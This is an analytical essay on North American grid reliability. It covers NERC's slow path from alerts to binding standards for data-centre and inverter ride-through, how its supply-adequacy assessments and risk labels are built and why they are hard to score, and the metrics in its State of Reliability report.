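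Similar incidents had begun earlier on the Texas grid, which had more than 25 of them from January 2023 onward, each of 100 to 450 MW. NERC examined them in January 2026 in a second incident review, which dealt with cryptocurrency mining. According to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, a trade-press article from July 2026, NERC found that a mine could shed between 17% and 95% of its demand within milliseconds of an ordinary fault. Counted from the first Texas incident, the response to this problem took about 18 months longer to begin than it appears to.

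NERC published its review of the Virginia disturbance on 8 January 2025, six months after the event. On 17 February the same territory lost about 1,500 MW again. NERC sent a Level 2 alert in September 2025 and asked for replies by 28 January 2026. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP November 2025 Update Letter* (2025), the alert went to transmission owners, planners, grid operators and distribution companies. It did not go to data centres as such, because NERC's register did not include them.

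E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* quotes NERC's finding from the replies that many companies had no specific procedures for large loads. NERC's board approved a Level 3 alert on 16 April 2026, and NERC issued it on 4 May. Its seven Essential Actions included modelling data centres, testing them before they connect, monitoring them and coordinating their protection with the grid's. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* lists the recipients, who were again grid companies and planners.

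Meanwhile, NERC published a guideline on large loads in May, after receiving more than 800 comments on the draft. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) explains that NERC addressed the guideline to developers, owners and equipment manufacturers as well as to registered entities. These groups choose the settings, but none of them had to follow the guideline.

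In March 2026 NERC told FERC that it would speed up its plans and submit the first binding standards by the end of the year. FERC made that deadline compulsory on 16 July. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the commissioners supported NERC's programme but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

The 3.8-gigawatt loss in Northern Virginia came six days later, at 07:56 on 22 July. It began when a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line out of service. About 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power, and the drop in demand raised the voltage. The high voltage then caused about another 1,100 MW to drop off the grid. These two losses add up to slightly more than PJM's total. PJM brought supply and demand back within their limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC allows, and the grid suffered no serious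 harm.

The second wave shows how such a disturbance might grow, because data centres that had ridden through the original fault disconnected after others did, and because of it. Wharton (2026) attributed the loss to the data centres' likely inability to ride through changes in voltage in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a set of slides he presented to PJM's operating committee. The committee's chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, thought the data centres were disconnecting too early and compared them to the solar and wind plants that had once done the same.

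In August NERC asked for comments on three new standards for what it calls computational loads. They cover connection studies and modelling data (CLO-001), operational data and communications (CLO-002), and protection and disturbance monitoring (CLO-003) (NERC, 2026). NERC also proposed to register two new kinds of company, the owners and the operators of these loads. In April it had suggested registering loads from 20 MW at 60 kilovolts, which are smaller than those the final standards cover. The industry approved the standards in October, as Patel reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026).

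Set side by side, the two histories look like this, with the time elapsed since the first large loss in brackets:

| Step | Solar and other inverters | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| First large loss | August 2016 | July 2024 |
| NERC's published analysis | June 2017 (10 months) | January 2025 (6 months) |
| First Level 2 alert | June 2017 (10 months) | September 2025 (14 months) |
| FERC orders standards | October 2023 (7 years 2 months) | July 2026 (2 years) |
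| NERC submits its first standards under the order | November 2024 (8 years 3 months) | November 2026 (2 years 4 months) |
| FERC approves a ride-through rule | July 2025 (8 years 11 months) | NERC expects to write one in 2027 |

NERC has plainly become faster, but the last row matters most. The first data-centre standards will give grid companies better information about these customers but set no minimum requirement to stay connected. A ride-through rule in 2027 would come about three years after the first Virginia disturbance, and would still need FERC's approval and time to take effect. Meanwhile, developers are choosing equipment for the data centres that will connect in the next few years. David Souder, who runs system operations at PJM, told the committee that such requirements need to be in place before the load arrives.

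Texas has moved ahead with its own standards. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that the state's utility commission voted 5–0 to require large computing loads to ride through temporary disturbances. The grid operator may disconnect those that fail to do so. Technology companies say this could cost them billions of dollars.

### Do companies act on what NERC publishes?

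The 2017 alert is the best evidence that alerts and lessons work. NERC described one specific failure, and the next comparable disturbance showed no sign of it. Conditions were favourable because the cause was clear, the remedy was a change to software settings, and the owners of the affected plants had to report back to NERC. It is hard to find another case in either history in which an alert or a lesson had such a visible effect.

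Repeated disturbances suggest that publication often has limited effect, though they are weaker evidence than they seem. The February 2025 loss in Virginia came 40 days after NERC's review, too soon for data centres to have changed much. By July 2026, however, they had had 18 months to make changes. Either many operators had kept their old settings or new data centres had opened with the same ones, and both possibilities would count against the guidance.

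The size of the losses is a poor measure, because the number of data centres grew quickly over those two years, as the number of solar plants had in the years before. Suppose a region has 4,000 MW of data centres and half of that load disconnects in a fault. If the load grows to 10,000 MW and only 30% disconnects the next time, the loss rises from 2,000 to 3,000 MW even though the typical data centre has become more robust. To separate growth from changes in robustness, NERC would need to know how much load was exposed to each fault and how much stayed connected. A count of large events also leaves out the faults that plants and data centres rode through because someone had followed NERC's advice.

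The replies to the Level 2 alert have a different limitation, because companies answered within about four months. Their lack of procedures shows how prepared they were when NERC issued the alert, but is little evidence of whether the alert worked. The replies to the Level 3 alert, due in August 2026, are a better test if NERC's questions overlap enough to compare the two. Companies would still be reporting on their own procedures, and a company can adopt a procedure without changing how a data centre responds to a fault.

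Ten years of public advice did not prevent a much worse repeat of the power plant failures in Texas's 2011 freeze. The 22 lessons from that freeze were available to every plant owner in the state. Some owners had surely made improvements, though no lesson could have prepared a plant for every temperature. In February 2021 a harsher freeze disabled plants across Texas again, and millions of people lost power.

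Where advice failed, the people who received it often could not act on it or had little reason to pay for the remedy. A data centre's operator wants above all to protect its computers. Switching to backup power at the first sign of trouble does that well, but it harms the grid and its other customers. NERC's alert goes to the utility, while the operator controls the settings. A binding standard or a condition of connecting to the grid could change this, but a better-written lesson would not.

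It can make sense to wait a year or two before writing that standard, while engineers work out the causes. If NERC had turned its first findings on solar plants into a rule in 2017, the rule might well have dealt with false frequency readings and missed the voltage spikes that caused trouble four months after the alert. Lessons and guidelines are easier to correct than a standard, which may take years to amend. FERC allowed for this in its data-centre order by letting NERC submit its standards in phases. But this argument doesn't justify the delay over momentary cessation, which NERC had described by 2017 and which took another eight years to restrict by rule.

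It is also too early to say whether the binding rules work better. FERC approved PRC-029 only in 2025, and the standard exempts some older inverters. The next few large faults in California and Texas should give a first indication, if the new recorders are in place to show which plants stayed connected.

Nobody can settle these questions without a record of which companies fixed what. In 2011 NERC admitted that it needed to get better at tracking the problems it identified until they were resolved. Panelists at that year's FERC conference said the two main challenges were communicating lessons widely and putting them into practice. NERC's *Board of Trustees Agenda* (2012) for the following February included a vote on an event analysis manual, and NERC now lists prompt tracking of corrective actions among the programme's aims.

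An aim is weaker than a published count of open and closed actions, and the alerts only partly make up for the lack of one, because they collect replies at one moment. PRC-030 goes further for inverter-based resources. When a plant's output changes unexpectedly, its owner must find the cause and correct it, and NERC can penalise an owner that does not. NERC can therefore follow a problem until it is corrected, but only at the plant that had it. If a neighbour with the same inverters reads about the problem and does nothing, PRC-030 does not apply until the output of the neighbour's own plant changes unexpectedly.

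## Seasonal and ten-year assessments of supply risk

In its reliability assessments, NERC tries to warn power companies and regulators of shortages in advance, whereas the lessons from Texas's 2011 freeze came after plants had failed. It publishes one assessment before each summer, one before each winter and one that covers the next ten years. Each estimates whether every part of the continent will have enough electricity to meet demand. NERC can only advise on supply, so it relies on others to act on its warnings. If they do and no shortage occurs, it is hard to tell whether the warning was right.

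### How NERC builds an assessment

NERC divides the continent into 23 assessment areas, many of which match a grid operator's territory. It starts with the plans of the companies in each area, which forecast their customers' demand and list the plants they expect to open and close. The six Regional Entities collect these figures, and a subcommittee of planners from across the industry checks them. A technical committee then reviews the draft assessment, and NERC's board decides whether to accept it. For NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), published in January 2026, the companies supplied their figures in July 2025, and NERC added some later changes where it could.

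The demand figure is a 50/50 forecast, meaning the actual peak is as likely to be above it as below. NERC also assumes that new plants and lines open on schedule, that old plants close when their owners have said they will, and that equipment is available about as often as in the past. The last assumption may be too optimistic, since forced outages at coal and gas plants rose in 2025 (DiGangi, *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, 2026).

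Planners then work out what would happen in worse conditions. NERC's *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025) includes the example of WECC-Basin, which covers Utah, southern Idaho and part of western Wyoming. The planners expected a winter peak of 11.1 gigawatts (GW) and found enough capacity to meet it. But an extreme combination of breakdowns and reduced output would leave the area 1.6 GW short (about a seventh of its peak demand) before imports. Its neighbours could probably cover that shortfall on an ordinary cold day, but perhaps not if the whole West were freezing.

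For the ten-year assessment, regional bodies, grid operators and utilities also simulate every hour of two future years, most recently 2027 and 2029, to estimate how often supply would fall short and by how much. Methods vary by area, and NERC acknowledges that this affects the results.

The peer reviewers know the system well enough to catch a plant that someone has counted twice. But they belong to the industry that supplied the figures, so they are less likely to catch an assumption that most of them share, such as that data centres will be built as fast as their developers say.

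### Reserve margins and the risks they hide

The simplest measure of adequacy is the reserve margin:

reserve margin = (expected capacity − expected peak demand) / expected peak demand

For the winter of 2026–27, PJM (2026) expects 182,426 MW of capacity and a peak of about 147,500 MW, which gives a margin of about 24%. It also expects to export about 3,200 MW to its neighbours, and counting those exports as demand lowers the margin to 21%. NERC compares each area's margin with a reference level, which reflects the risk that the area's planners or regulators accept.

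A margin gives no indication of how reliable the plants are. Suppose a small grid has ten plants of 100 MW each and a peak demand of 800 MW. Its reserve margin is 25%. It can lose two plants and still serve everyone, so customers go short only if three or more are out at once. If each plant is out with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a shortfall at the peak is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸

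The three subtracted terms are the chances that no plant, one plant or two plants are out. If each plant is out 8% of the time, these terms are 43.4%, 37.8% and 14.8%, which leaves a 4.0% chance of a shortfall. If each plant is out 9.2% of the time, the chance of a shortfall rises by about 40%, to 5.7%, even though the margin is still 25%.

Real plants do not fail independently, because a freeze can disable equipment at several of them on the same night or cut the gas supply to all of them. If one peak hour in twenty is bitterly cold, and each plant is out 25% of the time in those hours and just over 7% of the time in other peak hours, the average outage rate is still 8%. But the chance of a shortfall rises from 4.0% to 5.2%. Planners who used only the average would miss this increase and the fact that nearly half of the total risk falls in the cold hours.

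Loss-of-load expectation measures the risk directly, as the expected number of days or hours in a period when supply falls short of demand. Most official targets in North America allow one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. NERC counts hours in its ten-year assessment. If the small grid's demand reached 800 MW for 50 hours a year and stayed far lower the rest of the time, its loss-of-load expectation would be 2.0 hours a year with the better plants and 2.9 with the worse ones.

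On that scale, an hour when a whole city loses power counts the same as an hour when one suburb does. Expected unserved energy captures the difference by measuring the average amount of electricity, usually over a year, that customers would want but not get. For the small grid, it would be about 230 megawatt-hours a year at the lower outage rate and 340 at the higher one. To compare large grids with small ones, NERC divides this figure by the area's total demand for the year and gives the result in parts per million (ppm). 20 ppm is equivalent to cutting off every customer for about ten and a half minutes a year.

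NERC's projections for 2029 show how far these measures can diverge:

| Area | Reserve margin | Reference level | Expected hours short | Unserved energy (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERC-Central (around Tennessee) | 18.5% | 15.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PJM | 18.9% | 23.9% | 9.97 | 65.50 |
| WECC-Basin | 19.7% | 12.4% | 310 | 2,250 |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 30.8% | 13.8% | 3.64 | 18.84 |
| MISO (much of the central United States) | 8.6% | 8.5% | 6.61 | 42.39 |

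SERC-Central, PJM and WECC-Basin have almost the same margin, but the simulations showed no shortages in SERC-Central, about ten hours a year in PJM and 310 in WECC-Basin. The WECC-Basin result is so far from the rest that differences in method may explain part of the gap. Texas has more than twice its reference margin and still runs short for several hours.

These reserve margins are calculated for the summer peak hour, so they don't capture shortages that can come at other times. In MISO, most of the risk falls on summer afternoons and evenings, when demand is still high and solar output is fading. Texas has trouble on winter mornings before sunrise, when solar plants produce nothing.

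### What counts as high risk

NERC gives each area a label for each of the next five years. An area is at high risk if it meets any one of the conditions in the first row below, and at elevated risk if it avoids all of those but meets any one in the second:

| Label | Expected hours short per year | Unserved energy | Targets and scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | More than 2.4 | More than 20 ppm | The area misses the adequacy target set by its regulator or grid operator |
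| Elevated | 0.1 to 2.4 | 2 to 20 ppm | The area meets its target but could run short with plausible high demand or low supply |
| Normal | Less than 0.1 | Less than 2 ppm | The area meets its target and should have reserves even in those conditions |

According to *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), a set of slides Moura and Hegerle presented to FERC, the limits come partly from the one-day-in-ten-years rule and partly from a workshop report by NERC and the National Academy of Engineering. When the tests disagree, the area's official target overrides the simulations.

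Planners usually take "one day in ten years" to mean one day per decade on which a shortage occurs, however brief. NERC's limit of 2.4 hours a year adds up to 24 hours in ten years, which is another way to read the phrase but a more lenient one. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, one per decade averages 0.3 hours a year, so an area could have eight times as many before it reached NERC's limit. NERC partly makes up for this by also rating an area as high risk if it misses its own target.

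On the hourly test alone, the small grid in the example would be at elevated risk with an 8% outage rate and at high risk with a 9.2% rate. It would fail the energy test in both cases, because a grid with only ten plants loses a large share of its supply whenever several fail together.

Mark Olson, who manages NERC's reliability assessments, told POWER Magazine that "elevated" risk generally means extreme cold or heat is more likely to lead to a loss of load, given current plans. An area at elevated risk should have no shortage in a mild year, although readers can easily mistake the label for a forecast of one.

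### The forecasts of 2026

The ten-year assessment of January 2026 is the most pessimistic of NERC's current forecasts. It finds that 13 of the 23 areas have adequacy problems. It projects that summer peak demand across the continent will rise by 224 GW over ten years, 69% more than the 132 GW NERC had projected a year earlier, and that the winter peak will rise by 245 GW. New data centres account for most of the increase. PJM alone expects its summer peak to grow by 56 GW, to 210 GW in 2035. MISO moves from normal risk in 2026 to elevated in 2027 and high in 2028, and PJM reaches high risk in 2029.

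No newer long-term assessment had appeared by early December 2026. MISO's part of the next edition will draw on data from July 2026.

The outlook for the summer of 2026 was calmer. NERC found that every area had enough supply for normal conditions and that three faced elevated risk: New England, Saskatchewan and the Northwest. Energy Central, a power industry website, lists more than 58 GW of generating capacity added since the previous summer, just over half of it solar and batteries. FERC's *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026) also found supply adequate for normal conditions, but cited drought and thin snowpack as threats to hydropower. No area was at high risk, though analysts whom Larson interviewed for *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (2026) said this was temporary relief that left the underlying problem unsolved.

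NERC released its assessment of the 2026–27 winter on 18 November and judged the system better prepared than a year earlier, Walton reported. NERC warned about regions further east and also raised a concern about the Pacific Northwest, where most gas plants can burn only one fuel. Residential customers get priority for gas from interstate pipelines, so a plant without a second fuel may have to shut down in a cold snap even if its equipment is working.

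The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026) summarises FERC's own winter outlook. The country had gained 75 GW of net new capacity in a year, and the owners of 15 ageing coal plants had put off closing them. The expected winter peak was only 2.6% higher than the year before, so FERC thought supply should be enough for normal demand.

The seasonal assessments can be reassuring while the ten-year one is alarming. By November, most of the power plants and customers that will be on the grid in January already exist. The forecast for 2030 depends much more on which projects go ahead. Neither kind of assessment is designed to catch every danger to the grid. For example, measures of supply shortage would not register a sudden loss of demand like the one in Northern Virginia in July 2026.

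### Are the long-term warnings too gloomy?

In March 2026, Grid Strategies, a consulting firm that argues for more transmission between regions, published a review arguing that the risk may be less severe than NERC's ten-year assessment found. In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argued that NERC had left out generation that is likely to connect, undervalued imports and relied on forecasts that can overstate demand from data centres and other large loads. They wrote that with quick action, the grid could even be more reliable in five years than it is today.

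NERC's own account supports much of the point about generation. In July 2025 FERC approved a fast-track process for new plants in MISO, too late for NERC to include the plants in its model. They could add more than 20 GW at the summer peak by 2030, and NERC accepts that they would eliminate MISO's projected shortfall if they arrive as planned. NERC also assumes in its simulation for 2029 that 14 GW of existing plants in MISO will close, although it calls those closures uncertain. MISO could therefore lose its high-risk label even if NERC's calculations are correct.

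But planned projects often run late. At least 390 of nearly 900 transmission projects in NERC's data were already behind their original schedules. Brooks and colleagues accept that delays in connecting new plants and a lack of transmission between regions are serious risks.

Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reported that transfers between regions played a key part in avoiding planned blackouts in the cold of early 2026. An assessment that ignored imports would therefore overstate the risk of a shortage. But imports depend on the neighbour having power to spare, and a large storm can leave both regions short. Some regions can also import relatively little. PJM's maximum interchange, for example, is below 2% of its own generating capacity. NERC and the Regional Entities tested a common model for whole interconnections in 2025, and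 NERC wants to include this kind of analysis in its next long-term assessment. This should show which areas can rely on their neighbours.

The evidence on demand is mixed. After NERC had collected its data, both ERCOT and PJM revised their forecasts because some large projects had slowed or failed to appear, but requests to connect in later years kept rising. The summer 2026 assessment showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print*, a commentary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that several areas cut their forecasts because large customers were connecting late, while the combined peak still rose by more than 11 GW. These revisions are a good reason to doubt the figures for the next two or three years, but a weaker reason to expect low demand in 2035.

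Much of the disagreement arises because NERC and Grid Strategies answer different questions. NERC examines what would happen if companies carried out the plans they had reported by mid-2025 and took no extra steps to avoid a shortage, while Grid Strategies estimates what is likely to happen, including the extra steps companies will probably take. NERC says its projections are "not predictions of what will happen" and describes the risk analysis as a snapshot in time.

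That defence is fair, but a regulator deciding whether to keep an old coal plant open needs to know how likely a shortage is after everyone has made the adjustments they would make anyway. NERC's central case doesn't provide that number. It would help if NERC also published a second case, with the fast-track plants and a realistic rate of delays, so that readers could see how much of the risk depends on assumptions about new projects.

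### The cold of early 2026 as a test

Seasonal forecasts are easier to check because the outcome is known within months. In November 2025 NERC judged that every area had enough supply for a normal winter peak. It also named seven areas that could run short in more extreme conditions: the Maritimes, New England, SERC-East, SERC-Central, Texas, WECC-Basin and the Northwest. Two months later Winter Storm Fern began a long spell of severe cold across much of the continent.

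A joint review with NERC and the Regional Entities, which FERC published on 10 September 2026, found no significant disruption to the electricity or gas systems. Generator outages were about as large as in the arctic weather of January 2025, when they peaked at 71,022 MW and operators did not have to cut off customers, according to NERC. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott caused 90,500 MW of outages in the Eastern Interconnection, and operators in the Southeast cut 5,400 MW of firm load.

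The prediction that supply would be adequate did well, but the warnings are harder to judge. POWER Magazine counted 26 energy emergency alerts during the cold of early 2026, two of them at the highest level. Operators declare these alerts when they are running short of power or expect to. NERC's chief executive, who had classed the storm as a near miss, later said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge". This evidence is consistent with a forecast of risk in extreme cold, but also with many vaguer forecasts.

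Texas was one of the seven named areas, but its grid operator, ERCOT, did not declare an emergency or ask the public to save power (*Winter Storm Fern*, 2026). NERC may still have been right to name Texas, because demand there was much lower than it might have been. ERCOT (2026) estimated that oil and gas sites cut their demand by about 4,200 MW and cryptocurrency miners by about 4,100 MW. Without those cuts, the peak would have been about 84,600 MW, roughly a tenth higher than it was. The state might still have had enough power, but with less to spare.

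New England came closer to the danger NERC had warned of there, that a long cold spell would use up stored fuel faster than suppliers could replace it. Plants that can burn either gas or oil switched to oil, and the region burned about half of its stored supply in late January and early February, according to RTO Insider, a trade publication. ISO Newswire's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) reports that the region's grid operator normally publishes a 21-day energy forecast each week in winter and switched to daily updates during the cold. Companies responded by securing more fuel. The fact that the region got through the cold does not show that the warning was exaggerated.

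The most informative errors were in the inputs behind the warnings. PJM, which was not among the seven areas, averaged 18 to 19 GW of outages during what it called its strongest sustained cold since the 1990s. It had expected 15.9 GW, an error of 13% to 19% in an important input. Demand forecasts were more accurate in some places. According to NYSRC (2026), New York's reliability council, the state's winter peak was 24,317 MW, only 0.5% above the baseline forecast of 24,200 MW and well below the 25,239 MW that planners had expected in a one-in-ten case. New England's peak of 20,182 MW was also only slightly above its forecast for normal weather. Peak demand was therefore ordinary in both regions, but the cold lasted unusually long, and the storm tested their fuel supplies more than their total capacity.

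Capacity credits, which estimate how much of a plant's maximum output will be available when supply is tight, were less accurate. Grid Strategies' *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission* compares these credits with what plants produced at the peak. In PJM, gas plants supplied 82% of their credited capacity and wind farms 45%. In another region, gas supplied 63% and wind 280%. A gas plant may produce less than its credit because its power isn't needed, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that plants failed. But the difference between the two wind results shows how much wind output can depend on a storm's path.

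The joint review listed load forecasting among the areas the industry still needs to improve. It attributed much of the grid's performance that winter to preparation, NERC's cold-weather standards and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. The organizations that wrote the review also helped write or enforce those standards, so they have some interest in that explanation. The comparison with Elliott is consistent with it, but storms differ in strength and path, and nobody can test how the grid would have fared in this one without the standards.

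### Why warnings are hard to score

NERC's risk labels are harder to check against outcomes than weather forecasts are. Forecasters can check how often it rains when they give a 30% chance, because they make thousands of forecasts and people cannot prevent the rain. NERC makes a few dozen judgements a year about rare events that its readers are supposed to prevent. No published study appears to score its risk labels against outcomes over many years. NERC's winter assessment ends with a review of how the grid performed the previous winter, which is useful but does not give a long-run error rate.

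Shortages are rare enough that a single winter is weak evidence about the risk. Suppose each of the seven areas that NERC named had a 10% chance of a shortage, independently of the others. The chance of no shortages in any of them would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If each area's chance were 2%, that figure would be about 87%. A fivefold reduction in the risk would therefore make a winter without shortages less than twice as likely. The areas also share weather, so the absence of shortages in all seven is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

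The labels make scoring even harder because NERC attaches no single probability to them. A statement that an area *could* run short in extreme cold isn't refuted by a mild winter, or by extreme cold that causes no shortage. Testing it would require many winters with extreme cold, and the grid changes a great deal before enough of them have occurred.

A warning can also reduce the risk it describes. Suppose an area has a 20% chance of a shortage each winter if nobody acts. NERC publishes that estimate, companies buy extra fuel and operators delay maintenance, and the chance falls to 5%. The expected number of shortages over 20 such winters falls from four to one. Anyone who compared the record with the original forecast would conclude that NERC had overstated the risk fourfold, although its estimate of the risk without action was correct.

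A risk label can directly influence events, as one did in the Northwest. The Department of Energy used its emergency powers there in *Order No. 202-25-11*, citing NERC's finding of elevated risk as part of its case that an emergency existed. But NERC had found that the region had enough capacity for expected conditions and would probably need outside help only in extreme weather. Washington State challenged the order. If the region then avoids a shortage, that outcome alone can't show whether the order prevented one or imposed costs for no benefit.

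After a quiet winter, an organisation can count every warning of a shortage as a success, because a shortage would have proved it right and the absence of one suggests that people listened. Some of NERC's warnings surely did help, for example by prompting fuel purchases in New England. But because an organisation can claim success whatever happens, the claim should not raise anyone's confidence in the forecasts.

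A better approach is to score the parts of the forecast that a warning affects less. Over many years, actual peaks should exceed a 50/50 forecast about half the time, and peaks that fell consistently more often on one side would reveal a bias. Before making this comparison, planners need to add back any demand that was deliberately cut, as ERCOT did for Texas. They can also compare expected outages with actual ones, as in PJM, and the dates when projects opened with the dates companies had promised. NERC would also learn more from emergency alerts and the smallest reserve left during a storm than from the rare winters in which customers lose power.

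To judge the value of a warning, NERC would also need a record of who did what because of it. A utility that buys fuel in December could note whether it had planned the purchase before the warning. These records would be imperfect, since companies might credit NERC out of politeness or claim they had always meant to act. They would still help NERC tell whether people had prevented a shortage or one was never likely.

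## The State of Reliability report and how it measures past performance

Each year, usually in June, NERC publishes the *State of Reliability*, a review of how the bulk power system performed in the previous calendar year. An event analysis can explain why one line tripped, and a reliability assessment can estimate whether supply will run short. The *State of Reliability* tracks changes over time, such as whether lines trip more often than they used to. For this, NERC needs outage figures from every owner, including those that had an uneventful year, and the number of circuits to divide them by. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of high-voltage circuits in North America grew by 7%, from 28,018 to 30,014. If outages had also grown by 7%, the average circuit would have been as reliable as before.

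NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) compares 2024 with the four years before it. NERC says the review is meant to find trends and emerging risks, describe the health of the grid, and measure whether past efforts to reduce risk have worked. Measuring whether those efforts worked is the hardest of these, partly because NERC reports on the industry as a whole rather than on individual companies.

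### Where the numbers come from

NERC monitors the grid itself, but most of its figures come from these sources:

| Source | What it covers | Reporting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission Availability Data System (TADS) | Outages of lines and transformers | Mandatory | Omits brief outages below 200 kilovolts |
| Generating Availability Data System (GADS) | Outages and reduced output at power plants | Mandatory above a certain size | Covers conventional plants far better than solar |
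| Misoperation Information Data Analysis System (MIDAS) | Relays and other protection that acted wrongly or failed to act | Mandatory | The owner judges whether the equipment was at fault |
| Event Analysis Management System | Reports from event analysis | Voluntary | Companies choose whether to take part |
| Survey by a working group of the IEEE, an engineers' association | Customers who lost power | Voluntary | Participating utilities may not be typical |

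Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, a regional counterpart, also draws on the notices that companies must send under EOP-004.

Mandatory reporting prevents companies from leaving out a bad year, but they still have to classify what happened. In GADS, for example, an outage counts as maintenance rather than a forced outage if the owner could have postponed it past the following weekend. Two owners whose boilers have similar leaks might reasonably classify their outages differently.

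Size limits create another bias. Conventional units above 20 MW and wind farms above 75 MW report to GADS. Solar plants began reporting only in 2024, and only if they were larger than 100 MW. NERC left some of them out of that year's total because of errors in their data. NERC can therefore trace coal plants' outages back a decade, but it has only a short record for the solar plants behind many of the disturbances since 2016.

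Even simple totals should be checked. For 2020, NERC lists 828.1 gigawatt-hours of unserved demand over the 22 hours when operators were cutting customers off. That averages almost 38,000 MW, compared with about 14,300 MW in 2021, the year of the Texas disaster. The 2020 figure is probably a mistake, perhaps in the units.

### Rates and what they divide by

NERC's *Severity Risk Index (SRI)*, a web page, lists the indicators that NERC tracks. Apart from the reserve margin, which belongs to its forecasts, the main ones are:

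- Misoperation rate: the share of all actions by protective equipment that were wrong.
- Operating-limit exceedances: how often, and for how long, the grid went beyond a limit that protects against cascading failure.
- Frequency response: how strongly the grid resists a change in frequency after a sudden loss of supply.
- Energy emergency alerts: how many operators declared.
- Transmission outages by cause: automatic outages that began with failed equipment, failed protection or human error.

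The misoperation rate can fall even if nobody fixes a relay, because it depends on how often relays act as well as how often they act wrongly. Suppose relays act 1,000 times in a year and 70 of those actions are wrong, a misoperation rate of 7%. If more lightning the next year causes relays to act 1,400 times, again with 70 errors, the rate falls to 5%.

For power plants, NERC's headline figure is the weighted equivalent forced outage rate. Leaving aside some minor terms, it is

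rate = Σ C × (F + D) / Σ C × (S + F)

where, for each generating unit, *C* is its capacity, *F* is the hours it was out because of a failure, and *S* is the hours it was in service. *D* converts partial failures into full ones, so a unit that can produce only 80% of its capacity for ten hours adds two hours. Multiplying by *C* gives large units more weight.

The denominator leaves out the hours when a working plant stood idle because nobody needed its power. A plant that runs for 7,000 hours and is broken for 500 has a rate of 6.7%. If it runs for only 4,000 hours and is again broken for 500, its rate is 11.1%. A rising rate can therefore mean that plants break down more, that they run less, or both.

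### The severity risk index

The severity risk index combines losses of transmission, generation and customer load into one score for each day. NERC's *Severity Risk Index Enhancements* (2020) gives the formula, which can be written as

SRI = 1000 × (0.6 × R × L + 0.3 × T + 0.1 × G)

- *L* is the share of load lost because of failures in transmission or generation. NERC estimates it from the share of customers who lost power.
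- *R* reduces the score when power returns quickly. It is 1/4 if the average interruption lasted less than 50 minutes, 1/2 from 50 to 100 minutes, 3/4 from 100 to 200 minutes, and 1 from 200 minutes upwards.
- *T* is the share of transmission capacity that suffered a sustained automatic outage starting that day.
- *G* is the share of conventional generating capacity that failed that day, including partial failures.

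The score would be 0 if nothing failed and 1,000 if everything did. The 60%, 30% and 10% weights are a judgement about what matters most. NERC still cited the 2020 paper in the 2025 edition.

The highest score of 2024 came on 27 September, when Hurricane Helene struck the Southeast. NERC published the three weighted components, and dividing them by their weights recovers the approximate losses:

| Component | Loss | Calculation | Points |
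|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1.42% of capacity | 1000 × 0.1 × 0.0142 | 1.42 |
| Transmission | 0.80% of capacity | 1000 × 0.3 × 0.0080 | 2.41 |
| Lost load | 0.14%, after the adjustment for quick restoration | 1000 × 0.6 × 0.0014 | 0.85 |
| Total | | | 4.68 |

NERC's analysts generally regard a day that scores below 5 on the index as having had little impact on the bulk power system. Helene's day scored below 5, even though the storm caused the largest one-day loss of transmission in five years. Helene and Hurricane Milton, which followed less than two weeks later, together left more than 4.7 million customers without power, but the index excludes customers who lost power because of damage to local lines.

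NERC originally wanted to score events, but it had no consistent way to assign outages to them, so it scores days instead. One day's score can therefore combine unrelated problems. The second-worst day of 2024 was 9 January, when a winter storm hit the Northwest while tornadoes struck the East. The index also splits a storm that lasts several days across several daily scores.

Adding up the daily scores gives a total for the year:

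| Year | Generation | Transmission | Lost load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 338.8 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 477.9 |
| 2021 | 375.8 | 64.2 | 96.6 | 536.6 |
| 2022 | 404.2 | 59.9 | 55.2 | 519.3 |
| 2023 | 356.8 | 64.4 | 50.5 | 471.7 |
| 2024 | 380.2 | 61.1 | 51.8 | 493.0 |

Generation has the smallest weight but made up 77% of the total in 2024. Every day some power plants break down, but failures of the bulk power system rarely cut off many customers. The annual total is therefore mostly a count of generator breakdowns, which can't have been the purpose of giving lost load a weight of 60%.

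It also counts each breakdown only once. If a 750 MW coal unit fails in August and stays out until the following summer, it adds about 0.08 points on the first day and nothing after that. The forced outage rate counts every hour of the outage, so it measures long repairs better.

### The results for 2025

NERC published its review of 2025 on 24 June 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities, NERC found that the grid had remained reliable but its margin for error was shrinking. The weighted equivalent forced outage rate of conventional plants rose to 9.2%. NERC compared this with "historical norms rarely exceeding 8%", according to the trade publication Utility Dive. In the earlier example of a ten-plant grid, a rise of that size made a shortfall at peak demand about 40% more likely.

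NERC attributed the rise mainly to coal units and combined-cycle units, which burn gas and use the waste heat to drive a second turbine. Unavailable energy, which is what plants could have produced had they been available, grew by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal plants and 19.1 terawatt-hours for combined-cycle plants. These increases are equivalent to losing about 4,500 MW of coal plants and 2,200 MW of combined-cycle plants for a whole year. They also suggest that the higher rate is not just due to plants running less, because unavailable energy does not depend on how much a plant runs.

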